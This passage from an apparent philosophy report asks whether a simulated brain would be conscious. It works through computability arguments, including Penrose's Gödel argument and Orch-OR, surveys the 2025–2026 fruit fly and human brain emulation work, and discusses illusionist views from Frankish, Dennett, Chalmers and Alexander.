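The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, so y becomes 1 only if exactly one of x and u was 1. Suppose both switches start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0. The output is then 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. If somebody reaches in after the first step and sets y to 0, the output stays at 0 throughout. Kanai and Ma compare four machines that can all produce the original output:

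| Machine | Correct output for other inputs? | Does some part play the role of y? |
|---|---|---|
| Two memory registers that follow the rules and overwrite themselves at each step | Yes | Yes, one register throughout |
| A circuit with separate parts for x and y at every step, each used once | Yes, up to a fixed number of steps | Only a series of different parts |
| A table that lists the output for every series of inputs | Yes | No |
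| A recording of one run | No | No |

Only the pair of registers fully has the system's organisation. Holding y at 0 for ten steps requires fixing one register in the first machine but ten separate parts in the second. The table and the recording have no part that could be fixed to do this. An observer could label a table entry "y", but changing it would not have the effects that changing y has in the original system.

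This is at least the outline of an answer to Lerchner and McLean. An observer's choice of interpretation does not affect what happens when somebody interferes with a register. If a computer simulating Simone has a physical state for each of her neurons, and changing one of these states affects the others as it would in her brain, then her brain's organisation is in the machine and not just in somebody's description of it. Kanai and Ma say that whether an ordinary computer meets this condition depends on how its hardware and software work together.

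The pencil-and-paper Simone is a difficult case for Kanai and Ma. If the clerk records each neuron on its own card and rewrites it at every step, the cards resemble the two registers. If the clerk uses fresh paper for every step, as the original story suggests, no mark plays the role of a neuron for longer than a moment, and the paper resembles the circuit whose parts each work once. By this standard, whether the paper has Simone's organisation could depend on whether the clerk reuses the cards. Kanai and Ma do not say that this difference matters to consciousness. They leave that question to theories of consciousness, some of which hold that lasting feedback loops are essential.

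No real simulation would match a brain exactly, so Kanai and Ma also consider approximate copies. Suppose that the difference in experience is at most L times the difference in organisation. A simulation whose organisation differs from the brain's by less than ε would then differ in experience by less than L × ε. This would answer McLean's worry about coarse simulations, but only if the assumption is true. If a slight change in the chemistry of neurons could end an experience, the simulation would have to include the chemistry.

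Kanai and Ma also leave open which grain to use. The same computer has one organisation at the level of its transistors and another at the level of the neurons it simulates, and both may be real by their standard. Tononi and Koch choose the grain at which Φ is highest. Until functionalists have a rule of their own, they can say that Simone's organisation is present in the computer, but they won't have shown that it is the organisation that matters for consciousness.

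## Whether the brain is computable at all

Functionalists and most of their opponents agree that a computer could simulate Simone's brain, but disagree about whether the simulation would be conscious. Someone who rejects S avoids that dispute. If no program can reproduce the process that leads Simone to judge that she is conscious, no unconscious computer can reach the same judgement in the same way, so a computer's mistaken judgement cannot count against hers. She can keep the parity principle without having to find an ingredient that is present in brains, absent from simulations and undetectable by introspection, but she has to make a strong claim about physics.

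### What S claims

According to S, a computer could simulate everything that leads me to judge that I am conscious. "Could" means in principle, with no limit on time or memory, so the pencil-and-paper Simone would make S true. "Simulate" means that a program, given one state of the brain and the signals that reach it, computes the brain's later states to any desired precision. S can be true even if the program runs far slower than a brain and nobody can measure a living brain well enough to start it.

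S concerns only the causes of the judgement "I am conscious". If the brain contained a process that no program could reproduce, but that process affected only a person's sense of balance, S would still be true. So anyone who rejects S has to say that an irreproducible process helps cause that judgement.

People who claim that the brain is not computable must also mean the process that produces speech, not just the words. A large enough lookup table, like Yudkowsky's, would match everything Simone would ever say, whatever her brain does, because a person can tell apart only finitely many inputs in a lifetime. If her brain is not computable, no program can produce those words the way she does.

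People sometimes defend S by citing the Church–Turing thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* formulates it as the claim that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can carry out every effective computation. A computation is effective if a clerk could do it by following rules step by step, without any insight. The entry warns that recent writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. The thesis concerns what rule-followers can calculate, and does not settle whether neurons do something that no rule-follower could calculate.

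*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) defines the physical Church–Turing thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can simulate how any physical system changes, to arbitrary accuracy, from its initial conditions and the laws of physics. If the thesis is true, the brain is computable. Mark O'Brien's case for computationalism assumed a similar thesis. The original Church–Turing thesis is about procedures, and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini named the mistake of inferring directly from it that the mind is a computer the "Church–Turing fallacy". Simulating a brain doesn't require the full physical thesis, because it would still be possible if black holes turned out to be uncomputable, as long as brains were computable.

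In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 reply to the physicist Roger Penrose, Aaronson sees no compelling reason to think that any physical process solves uncomputable problems. He adds in a later post, *On whether we're living in a simulation*, that the deepest discoveries about quantum gravity also favour the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer could simulate any physical process. The thesis is hard to check, however. For example, the standard theory of particles treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and when physicists divide space into a grid to simulate such theories, they get an unwanted extra symmetry. They have made progress on ways around this, such as simulating a theory with one more dimension that has the wanted theory on its boundary. The problem is unlikely to matter for a brain, since ordinary chemistry hardly depends on the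 difference between left-handed and right-handed particles.

### Noise and chaos

Many people's first objection to S is that brains are too unpredictable to simulate. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If a measurement of the brain is wrong by ε, and the error grows at a rate λ, a prediction stays within a tolerance Δ only until

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

If errors grew tenfold every second, measuring the brain a thousand times more precisely would give only three more seconds of accurate prediction. But this limit comes from measurement, because a program given exact starting values can follow a chaotic system for as long as one likes by keeping more digits.

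Brains are also noisy. Molecules jostle at random, and whether a synapse releases its chemical signal on a given occasion depends partly on chance. A program can imitate this by drawing random numbers, and Aaronson's statement of the physical thesis allows for a Turing machine that does so. An endless series of coin tosses is almost certain not to be the output of any program without a source of randomness, but in that strict sense a laptop attached to a Geiger counter would be uncomputable too.

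A simulation of Simone that starts in her present state will therefore soon have different thoughts from hers, so it shows only one way she might have gone on. Aaronson describes the best one could hope for in the quantum case. Someone tells you to write a paper, and afterwards shows you a program that draws papers from the same probability distribution as you do. Enough tests could show that the program fits you extremely well, even if it never produced the paper you wrote.

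This is enough for the two beliefs to conflict. If somebody asks both Simones whether they are conscious, one might say "Of course" and the other "Yes, but why do you ask?" The original Simone could have given the second answer if a few molecules had moved differently, and she would have reached it by the same kind of process. Noise would let her avoid the conflict only if a slight disturbance could make her sincerely deny being conscious, and people's answers to this question are much steadier than that.

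Quantum mechanics adds another limit: the no-cloning theorem, which says that nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. If a good copy of Simone had to include her brain's quantum state, a scanner could transfer that state only by destroying the original. The theorem limits what anyone can find out about her brain, but not what a program could compute from a given starting state. A simulation of somebody very much like her would still raise the same worry.

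### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that no program could match a human mind comes from mathematical logic. The philosopher John Lucas published a version in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind*.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply mechanically. It is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction from it. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F contained a proof of G, G would be false. F includes enough arithmetic for the proof to be checked within it, so F would also contain a proof that G is false, and would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true.

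Lucas and Penrose apply this to a person's own reasoning, roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a program reproduces all my mathematical reasoning. Then there is a formal system F whose theorems are exactly the statements that I could in principle prove.
2. I can see that F is consistent, because my reasoning is sound.
3. It follows from Gödel's result that G is true, so I have proved G.
4. F contains no proof of G, so I have proved something that is not a theorem of F.
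5. This contradicts the supposition. No program reproduces all my mathematical reasoning, and so none can simulate the brain that does it.

Critics mostly reject the claim that I can see that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes the conditional "if F is consistent, then G is true", and F contains a proof of that too. I get beyond F only by adding that F is consistent. But Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind contains no proof of its own consistency. So if my reasoning is F, and I prove that it is consistent, it must be inconsistent. A person whose mind was a program would be unable to establish that their own reasoning was consistent, and real people seem unable to either.

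Experts have been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege was confident in his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Aaronson is very confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and thinks that those of standard set theory seem to be. He has no idea whether they remain consistent when somebody adds an axiom about one especially enormous kind of infinite set. He makes these guesses by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not stop a program from doing the same. Alan Turing had already answered the argument from Gödel's theorem in his paper on the Turing test, where he replied that humans make mistakes, so there is no reason to require a machine to be infallible.

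It is also hard to know what F is. A program that reproduced a mathematician's reasoning would presumably be enormous, and the mathematician might not recognise it as their own. Trusting one's own reasoning is different from inspecting a huge, unfamiliar system and seeing that it contains no contradiction.

Penrose's supporters can reply that a computer only announces that the axioms are consistent, while a person sees that they are. Aaronson asks why they would then need axioms, when they could just as well appeal to the taste of a fresh strawberry. The argument would then depend on the difference between having an experience and claiming to have one, which was the original problem.

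Even if Penrose's argument succeeded, it would only be about mathematical understanding. Simone may never have proved a theorem, but she still judges that she is conscious. To challenge S, Penrose also has to claim that this judgement depends on the same uncomputable ability as mathematical understanding.

In the talk that Aaronson was answering, Penrose suggested setting Gödel aside and arguing from evolution. He argued that a special algorithm for finding mathematical truths would not have helped our ancestors escape from sabre-toothed tigers, so natural selection must have given us a general capacity to understand, which he thinks is not an algorithm. Aaronson replies that claims that something could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. Penrose also seems to assume his conclusion, since a general capacity could be an algorithm too.

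### Penrose and Hameroff's proposal

A mind that does something uncomputable needs uncomputable physics. In their theory of orchestrated objective reduction, Penrose and Stuart Hameroff proposed where in the brain such physics might be found. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of states that we would normally think exclude one another. According to the theory, superpositions form in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and brain activity "orchestrates" them before they collapse. Gravity causes each superposition to collapse into a single state, and each collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

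Standard quantum mechanics has no such gravitational collapse. Penrose believes that the theory, taken literally, implies that the world constantly splits into many worlds. He considers this absurd enough to show that the theory needs changing.

The result of the collapse must also be uncomputable. If it were merely random, a program could imitate it with random numbers. So for S to be false for the reason Penrose and Hameroff give, gravity must cause collapse, the outcomes must be impossible for any program to reproduce, microtubules must stay in superposition long enough for gravity to cause the collapse, and the outcomes must affect what people judge about themselves.

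Most of the evidence concerns the microtubules. Contact with warm surroundings quickly destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would take between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain. The neural activity that matters for thought takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed the calculation in 2002. Chandaria and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Wiest and Puniani of experiments that report quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, but describe these claims as contested. The mainstream view is still that the brain is a classical system that standard numerical methods could in principle simulate.

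If the experiments are right, they weaken Tegmark's objection. But they would not show that the brain does anything uncomputable, because a computer can in principle simulate ordinary quantum effects. Showing uncomputability would take evidence for a new law of collapse. In 2016, Aaronson mentioned that Bouwmeester's group was working on a test of gravitational collapse, and said he would go on assuming that quantum mechanics is correct until somebody observes a departure from it.

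Aaronson admires Penrose for trying to name a physical difference between brains and computers. He thinks Searle's appeal to the brain's "causal powers" failed to do this. But Aaronson does not see how uncomputability would explain consciousness. No computer program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but Aaronson finds a hypothetical device that could do this just as "robotic" as an ordinary computer. He compares giving the brain such an ability to a big hardware upgrade.

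His complaint suggests a way to revive the original problem. Suppose engineers build a machine that uses Penrose's new physics to reproduce Simone's brain. It too says that it is conscious. Is it right? Penrose and Hameroff can say that it is if it has the right collapses, because in their theory each orchestrated collapse is a moment of experience. They can therefore accept the parity principle for every real duplicate of Simone's process. Someone who believes that the brain is uncomputable but does not connect this to experience cannot give this answer.

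Aaronson takes seriously the idea that consciousness might require physical details that nobody can copy, such as microscopic events that have gone unrecorded since the early universe and that the brain amplifies. This would be a reason to doubt M but not to reject S, since he still thinks a program could simulate the physics.

### Not computable, or only too expensive

Chandaria and colleagues describe two other reasons a computer might be unable to simulate the brain. One comes from Hava Siegelmann, who showed that certain neural networks could in principle compute functions that no Turing machine can. Their connection strengths are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A single strength could encode whether each possible program eventually stops, and the network could read off these answers one digit at a time.

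If synapses worked like this, S could be false. But the later digits would have to matter and be protected from noise. If random jostling changes a synapse's strength by one part in a million, anything stored beyond about the sixth digit is lost. A computer that kept a few more digits and added some random variation would work just as well.

The other possibility is that the brain is computable but no computer could ever finish simulating it. A program needs 2ⁿ numbers to describe a general quantum state of n particles with two states each. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on delicate quantum states shared by many particles, no ordinary computer that anyone could build could simulate it.

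This would refute McLean's practical version of computational functionalism, but not S. The argument about Simone uses an imaginary computer of unlimited power, which might cast doubt on her judgement even if it could not fit in the universe. Some people who say that a computer could simulate a brain may mean a real machine. If so, they could consistently give up that belief and still accept S.

### How far brain simulation has got

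*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "emulation" for what this report calls "brain simulation". It contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or report that it had no memory of it.

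*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), which summarizes the same research, sets a minimum standard. A model must include nearly all the brain's neurons, use an accurate map of their synapses, distinguish cell types, and run at the time scale on which neurons fire. The table gives approximate neuron counts and examples of what models had reproduced by 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | What models reproduced |
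|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Basic behaviours, in a simulated body and surroundings |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | How neurons in one circuit respond to eye position; holding position in moving water |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Responses involved in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | Responses of a small part of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Coarse patterns of activity seen in brain scans |

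The best example of a model based on a real wiring map, or connectome, is Philip Shiu and colleagues' simulation of the fruit fly brain, which has more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The researchers adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model then agreed with experiments on 91% of 164 predictions, which is impressive for a model with no hormones, no direct electrical connections between neurons, and no activity until stimulated. However, the predictions cover only a few well-studied circuits.

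In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu works, connected this brain model to a virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. An online post, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, quotes the company's chief executive as saying "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more limited system, in which separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and the brain model steers them through a handful of neurons. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and what the fly sees has little effect on what it does. Learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

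In September 2026, the Janelia research campus, Google and other partners released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). Programmers soon released demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He also reports that one fly had learned a single track of a music game and barely used its vision (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

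A model that Janelia researchers presented that November connects the nervous system to the body more fully. 许 (2026) explains in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that the team linked the nerve cord's motor neurons to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When the team prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that in living flies. Stimulating those neurons as the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

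Simulations of the human brain are much larger but include far less of the actual wiring. One had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics processors and was 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Its builders had no map of individual connections, so they used scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide to estimate how likely neurons in one cube were to connect with those in another. After they fitted the model to a person's brain scans, its activity correlated with the scans at 0.75 across the cortex. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and the first release of that data included only 104 fully checked neurons.

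None of this tests S for a human brain. The fly models reproduce steering and feeding, and nobody expects a fly to judge that it is conscious. The human model has about the right number of neurons, but not any particular person's connections. If it never judged that it was conscious, the obvious explanation would be that its wiring was wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know which biological details a faithful model needs, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away.

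A more complete model would also have to reproduce the process that produces the brain's activity. Different combinations of settings can produce the same overall activity, so a model could match a person's scans, and even their words, while working differently from their brain. Passing many detailed tests of how the model's parts affect one another would be good evidence for S. Evidence against S is harder to get from recordings of the brain, because every finite set of recordings can be reproduced by some program. It would probably have to come from physics, through the discovery of an uncomputable law and signs that neurons use it.

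## The view that belief in one's own consciousness is an illusion

Illusionists reject C, the claim that I am conscious, which is the claim in the conflict that people are least willing to give up. They can accept that a computer could simulate Simone's brain, that the simulation would not be phenomenally conscious, and that its judgement "I am conscious" is as good as hers. They conclude that both judgements are false. On their view, Simone never knew that she was conscious, so the simulation does not threaten any such knowledge.

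### What illusionists deny

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Someone who seems to have this power might really have it, in which case physics needs revising. They might instead be using a known force, such as electromagnetism, or doing a conjuring trick. Similarly, dualists think that consciousness requires new basic principles, most physicalists try to explain it with the science we have, and illusionists think it is an illusion and try to explain how the illusion is produced.

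Illusionists deny that experiences have felt qualities, which Frankish calls phenomenal properties. He proposes that experiences instead have quasi-phenomenal properties, which are physical properties that people misrepresent as phenomenal when they introspect. For example, when Simone looks at a tomato, her visual system enters a complicated state. She can recognise this state when it recurs, but she has no access to how it works, so she represents it as a simple, indescribable redness. The state and her representation of it both exist, but nothing has the quality she attributes to the state.

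The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey illustrates this with the Penrose triangle, a drawing of an object that could not exist in three dimensions. Richard Gregory built an object that looks like the impossible triangle from one angle and nothing like it from most others. Humphrey thinks introspection is like that one angle, because it makes a brain state seem to have magical properties. Understanding the illusion doesn't dispel it, so an illusionist with toothache is as strongly inclined as anyone else to judge that the pain has an awful felt quality.

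Many physicalists hold a weaker view, that feelings are real but are not private, indescribable or non-physical, even though they may seem to be. This view does not deny C. Frankish doubts that it is stable. He cannot see what remains of feelings without the properties that made them seem special, except a physical state that causes people to judge that they have feelings. A physicalist who thinks that pain is a process in neurons will answer that this physical state is the pain.

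### Whether this makes people zombies

If zombies lack nothing but phenomenal consciousness, illusionists have to say that people are zombies. A critic in The New York Review of Books quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett as writing "We're all zombies" and adding in a footnote that it would be desperately dishonest to quote the remark out of context.

Philosophers usually describe zombies as completely dark inside, but illusionists don't think people are like that. According to Frankish, to have an inner life is to be aware of one's own states in a way that creates the illusion of felt qualities. A zombie has the same introspective mechanisms as a person, so on this view it has an inner life too. He thinks people who imagine a zombie as dark inside are imagining a creature with different mechanisms.

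He also finds two meanings in the phrase "something it is like". It can refer to felt qualities, which nothing has, or it can mean that a creature represents its own experiences to itself, much as it represents objects around it. Simone and her simulation are both unconscious in the first sense, and both conscious in the second if the simulation really contains her introspective mechanisms. Since they have the same status in either sense, an illusionist doesn't need to find something that makes her judgement true and the simulation's false.

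Illusionists can still talk about how things feel. Frankish imagines a theatregoer, Lucy, who says after a performance of *King Lear* that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. She is talking about a fictional anguish, not the actor's gestures, which were not heart-breaking in themselves. Her remark makes sense even though there was no real anguish on the stage. Frankish understands talk of felt qualities in the same way, except that most people don't realise these qualities are fictional.

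### Dennett's missing red stripe

Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, traces the belief in qualia to a mistake about how brains represent things. The eye and ear turn light and sound into electrical pulses in neurons, and the brain can compare, sort and act on these pulses as they are. The mistake, according to Dennett, is to suppose that the brain must turn them back into private, subjective colours and sounds. He compares this to hunter-gatherers who watch a film on a DVD player and assume that there must be colours and sounds on the disc. The disc holds only patterns, which the player, unlike a brain, has to turn back into colour and sound for an audience.

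He gives the example of a military drone whose software detects red crosses in the camera's digital signal so that it never fires on an ambulance. Adding a screen inside the drone to display the crosses in red would only make it heavier.

If someone stares at an American flag printed in the opposite colours and then looks away, they seem to see red stripes. Nothing in front of them is red, and Dennett denies that there is a red stripe in their brain or mind either. He thinks that a judgement that there is a red stripe has occurred, in the form of a pattern of pulses, and that this is enough for them to seem to see one. On his view, the apparent quality is an effect of the judgement, not its cause as people normally assume.

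Dennett once put this to Block, who had just taken a test of which half of his brain mainly handled language. Block was slower to recognise words flashed on the left, and they had seemed blurry to him. Dennett asked whether the words had been hard to recognise because they were blurry, or had seemed blurry because he noticed the difficulty. Block admitted that he could not tell by introspection. This is good evidence that people can be wrong about what causes their judgements about experience, but it is not evidence that the words didn't look blurry to Block.

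Dennett's argument works best against the idea that qualia are a display the brain produces in addition to its ordinary activity. A physicalist can agree that there is no such display and still say that some patterns of pulses are experiences. The drone example doesn't refute this, since the physicalist isn't claiming that every system that can detect red also experiences it.

### The meta-problem

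People say that consciousness is mysterious, and these remarks have causes whether or not illusionists are right. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, uses "the hard problem" for the question of why physical processes in the brain give rise to experience at all, and "the meta-problem" for the question of why people think and say that there is a hard problem. Since solving the meta-problem means explaining behaviour, ordinary psychology and neuroscience should be able to do it, at least in principle.

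An explanation counts as a solution only if it doesn't mention consciousness or anything equivalent, such as qualia. "People find consciousness puzzling because it is puzzling, and they notice this" might be true, but we would still have to explain consciousness first.

Chalmers often approaches the problem by asking how an engineer would design a robot. Like his computer system that saw the red tricycle, the robot would have no access to the details of its own circuits. It might instead keep track of its states in the way a visual system could represent colours. The visual system could place every colour on three scales, one from red to green, one from blue to yellow and one for brightness. It would then represent objects as having simple colour qualities, without any information about the physics of their surfaces. If the robot modelled its own mind this way, its inner states would seem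 to it to have simple qualities that no physical description includes.

Most such explanations have the problem that they apply equally well to beliefs. People know that they believe Canberra is in Australia without knowing how their brains store this fact, but few find the belief mysterious in the way that pain is. Chalmers thinks the difference may be that we seem to be directly acquainted with our experiences and the qualities they present, but not with our beliefs. This sense of acquaintance would itself need explaining. He also notes that people readily accept that colours are not really on the surfaces of objects, but fiercely resist the suggestion that pains are not really felt. An explanation that treats colours and pains alike also has to account for this difference in reaction.

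Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a program that draws logical conclusions from a few assumptions about its own states. Its statements have some of the structure of people's claims about experience. Chalmers observes that the program is so simple that most people would deny that it is conscious. The program shows that a system can make some of these claims for reasons unconnected with experience, but it is nothing like a functional duplicate of a person.

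### Why zombies would talk about qualia

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to derive all our talk about being conscious from ordinary human abilities. He imagines zombies who can do everything people can do, and asks whether they would say they are conscious, rather than assuming that they would.

The zombies have only limited access to their own workings. One that saw the words "PARIS IN THE THE SPRINGTIME" might well report a single "the", because the part of its mind that produces speech receives a tidied-up version of what its eyes took in.

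To explain how it knows that a rose is red, a zombie would have to say that it had received some visual information, examined it and found that the rose was red. It cannot explain this by describing its eyes and nerves. Alexander points out that it also would not say that its mouth had simply moved when it called the rose red, because a zombie can tell deliberate speech from a spasm, just as people can.

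The zombie could also say something about the form of this information. It could draw the rose fairly accurately, with the right number of petals and the right bend in the stem. A description that detailed in words would be as long as a novella. It could also quickly judge whether the flower was farther from the first leaf than that leaf was from the bottom of the stem. So the information must be something like a picture on a two-dimensional grid, not a list of sentences.

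In the last step, Alexander concludes that the zombie must receive the colour of each point on the grid in a form it recognises immediately, rather than as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, as in an image file. A person who saw a page of such numbers for a tenth of a second could not say what the picture showed, yet the zombie can take in a far larger scene in that time. If asked to describe the colours, the zombie would say that each point gave it a sudden, irreducible sense of being a certain colour. Alexander cannot see how this differs from a person's claim to experience "the mysterious redness of red".

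Alexander's argument about the numbers is not quite right, because a computer can process millions of them in a tenth of a second, and the zombie's visual system might do the same. But he doesn't need to rule numbers out. He only needs the part of the zombie that speaks to be able to tell the colours apart without being able to inspect the code behind them. The colours will then seem simple to that part, whatever the code is. This explanation is close to Chalmers's suggestion about the robot and has the same gap. It explains why the zombie would call its colours irreducible, but not why it would find them mysterious when it presumably doesn't find its beliefs mysterious.

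Alexander presents his derivation as a reply to a summary of Yudkowsky's argument in *Zombies! Zombies?*. According to this summary, it is extraordinarily improbable that beings would discuss their qualia at such length if they had none. One can state the disagreement with Bayes' rule. Let R be the fact that a certain being reports having qualia. Then

odds that it is conscious, given R = odds beforehand × Pr(R if conscious) / Pr(R if not conscious)

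Suppose that reports like ours are a million times more likely from a conscious being than from an unconscious one. An observer who starts with odds of a thousand to one against the being's consciousness should then, after hearing the reports, put the odds at a thousand to one in favour. But if Alexander is right, any being with human abilities would make these reports whether or not it was conscious. The reports would be about equally likely either way, so they would leave the odds where they were. The simulated Simone's remarks would be no evidence that she is conscious, and the original Simone's remarks would give an outside observer no evidence that the original is conscious either.

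Alexander stipulates that his zombies have no experience, but he also gives them a detailed picture of their surroundings that they can examine, remember and describe. Yudkowsky has a good reply, which is that these zombies would be conscious if consciousness is a process of this kind, as the Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle suggests. The derivation does not mention experience, but experience could still be involved, just as an explanation of how a kettle boils water need not mention molecules, even though the water boils because of how its molecules move.

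Alexander is unsure what follows. If people can talk about qualia without having them, then epiphenomenalism is less vulnerable to the objection that it stops consciousness from causing the talk. But it would still not explain why the talk matches consciousness, which Yudkowsky also objects to. Alexander thinks the derivation may help illusionists most, since they have to explain the talk without the qualia. But he still feels that there is somebody there to appreciate the redness, and he does not think illusionists have explained that feeling.

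### From an explanation to an illusion

An explanation of why people believe something does not usually show that the belief is false. Chalmers sets out what an illusionist would have to add:

1. What people believe about consciousness can be correctly explained in a way that is independent of consciousness itself.
2. Beliefs about consciousness that have an explanation of this kind are not justified.
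3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Belief in UFOs loses its support in the same way. Chalmers replies that an explanation can be independent of a thing in several senses, one of which is merely that it doesn't mention the thing. A physicist could explain why people believe in tables by describing particles, light and brains, without using the word "table". Tables would still cause those beliefs, and nobody would start to doubt that tables exist. Similarly, consciousness might carry out the process that leads people to say they are conscious, as fluid carries out the computation in Block's hydraulic computer. Chalmers can also appeal to his view that having experiences is what justifies believing in them.

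He admits that some discomfort remains. If something else could have carried out the same process, it seems lucky that consciousness does so in us. This luck is harder to dismiss for someone who believes an actual computer simulation would be unconscious, since they cannot treat the unlucky cases as merely possible.

Frankish has another argument for illusionism, which doesn't assume that consciousness is non-physical. He argues that when something resists physical explanation and can be detected from only one point of view, the simplest hypothesis is usually that it is an illusion. People can detect felt qualities only by introspection, and they have no second way of introspecting to check the first. Scientists who look at the brain from outside don't find these qualities. The lack of an independent check made it difficult for Simone to defend her judgement against the simulation's, and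 Frankish takes it as a reason to think her judgement is false.

This argument is only as strong as the explanation illusionists can offer in place of felt qualities, and that explanation is still incomplete. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, doubts that completing it would help. He argues that every main position on consciousness can give its own account of why people report felt qualities, and that we cannot tell which account is correct.

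In *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, James Tartaglia accepts that consciousness must be an illusion if physicalism is true, but he rejects physicalism. He argues that physicalist illusionism undermines both the evidence for our physical picture of the world and any rational basis for our judgements about consciousness. Frankish can reply to the first objection that physicists' evidence is the information they get by seeing and hearing. He still believes in seeing and hearing, as states that the senses produce and that carry information.

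### Whether an illusion is already an experience

Many people think that illusionism refutes itself because you can't seem to be in pain without something hurting, whereas a stick in water can look bent without being bent. Searle makes this objection in a passage that Frankish quotes: "the existence of the appearance *is* the reality".

Frankish answers that "seem" has two meanings here. If a pain seems present in the sense that a person has an experience that feels like pain, then there is an experience. But illusionists mean only that the person represents themselves as having such an experience, and people can represent things that don't exist. Insisting that the representation must itself have a feel assumes what illusionists deny. The illusion also doesn't need an observer inside the head. Once the brain has produced the representation, many separate systems respond to it, none of which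 is conscious on its own.

Chalmers rejects illusionism but agrees that it is coherent. He points out that people commonly think they see everything in front of them in full detail, when they see only a small area clearly. This judgement about experience is false, and people can make it without having an extra experience of detail. Illusionists explain every apparent experience in the same way, as a false judgement that need not come with any experience.

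Illusionists still have to explain how people can represent a felt quality if nothing has ever had one. Frankish suggests that the concept combines a general idea of a simple inner quality, known directly, with an ability to recognise particular sensory states when they recur. Together these produce the thought "this kind of inner quality", which refers to nothing. Similarly, a gullible guest at a séance who points and says "that kind of ectoplasm" has recognised something, probably a piece of cloth, but ectoplasm doesn't exist.

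Chalmers thinks that illusionism is coherent but false. His main argument is that people sometimes feel pain, but if illusionism is true, nobody does, so illusionism is false. An illusionist will say that this begs the question. Chalmers answers that it was obvious that people feel pain before anyone had a theory of consciousness, and that this is more obvious than any premise of an argument for illusionism. The illusionist can agree that it is obvious and add that illusionism predicts it will seem so. Chalmers accepts this too, but says that his evidence is the pain itself, not how obvious it seems that people feel pain.

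A simulated Chalmers would make the same argument with the same confidence, so someone who believes such a simulation could be unconscious cannot conclude that the first premise must be true because it seems obvious.

Some philosophers try to defend consciousness while claiming less about it. In *New Essay in Draft* (2016), Eric Schwitzgebel defines it by pointing to things that are conscious, such as sights, vivid emotions and dreams, and things that are not, such as the release of growth hormone. He thinks consciousness in this innocent sense exists even if nobody knows it infallibly and it turns out to be physical. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish also starts from whatever people call "conscious experience", but leaves open whether it has felt qualities or only seems to. He could therefore accept all of Schwitzgebel's examples and still ask what they have in common.

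### "Conscious" as a word for certain processes

Some physicalists agree with illusionists about what happens in the brain but see no reason to deny that people are conscious. They treat "conscious" as a high-level word, like "alive". People once thought that living things must contain a special vital force. Biologists explained growth, metabolism and reproduction without one, and concluded that life consists of such processes, not that nothing is alive. These physicalists likewise think that being conscious consists of processes such as perceiving, remembering and keeping track of one's own states. On their view, there is no illusion to explain, though some theories about what the word "conscious" refers to are false.

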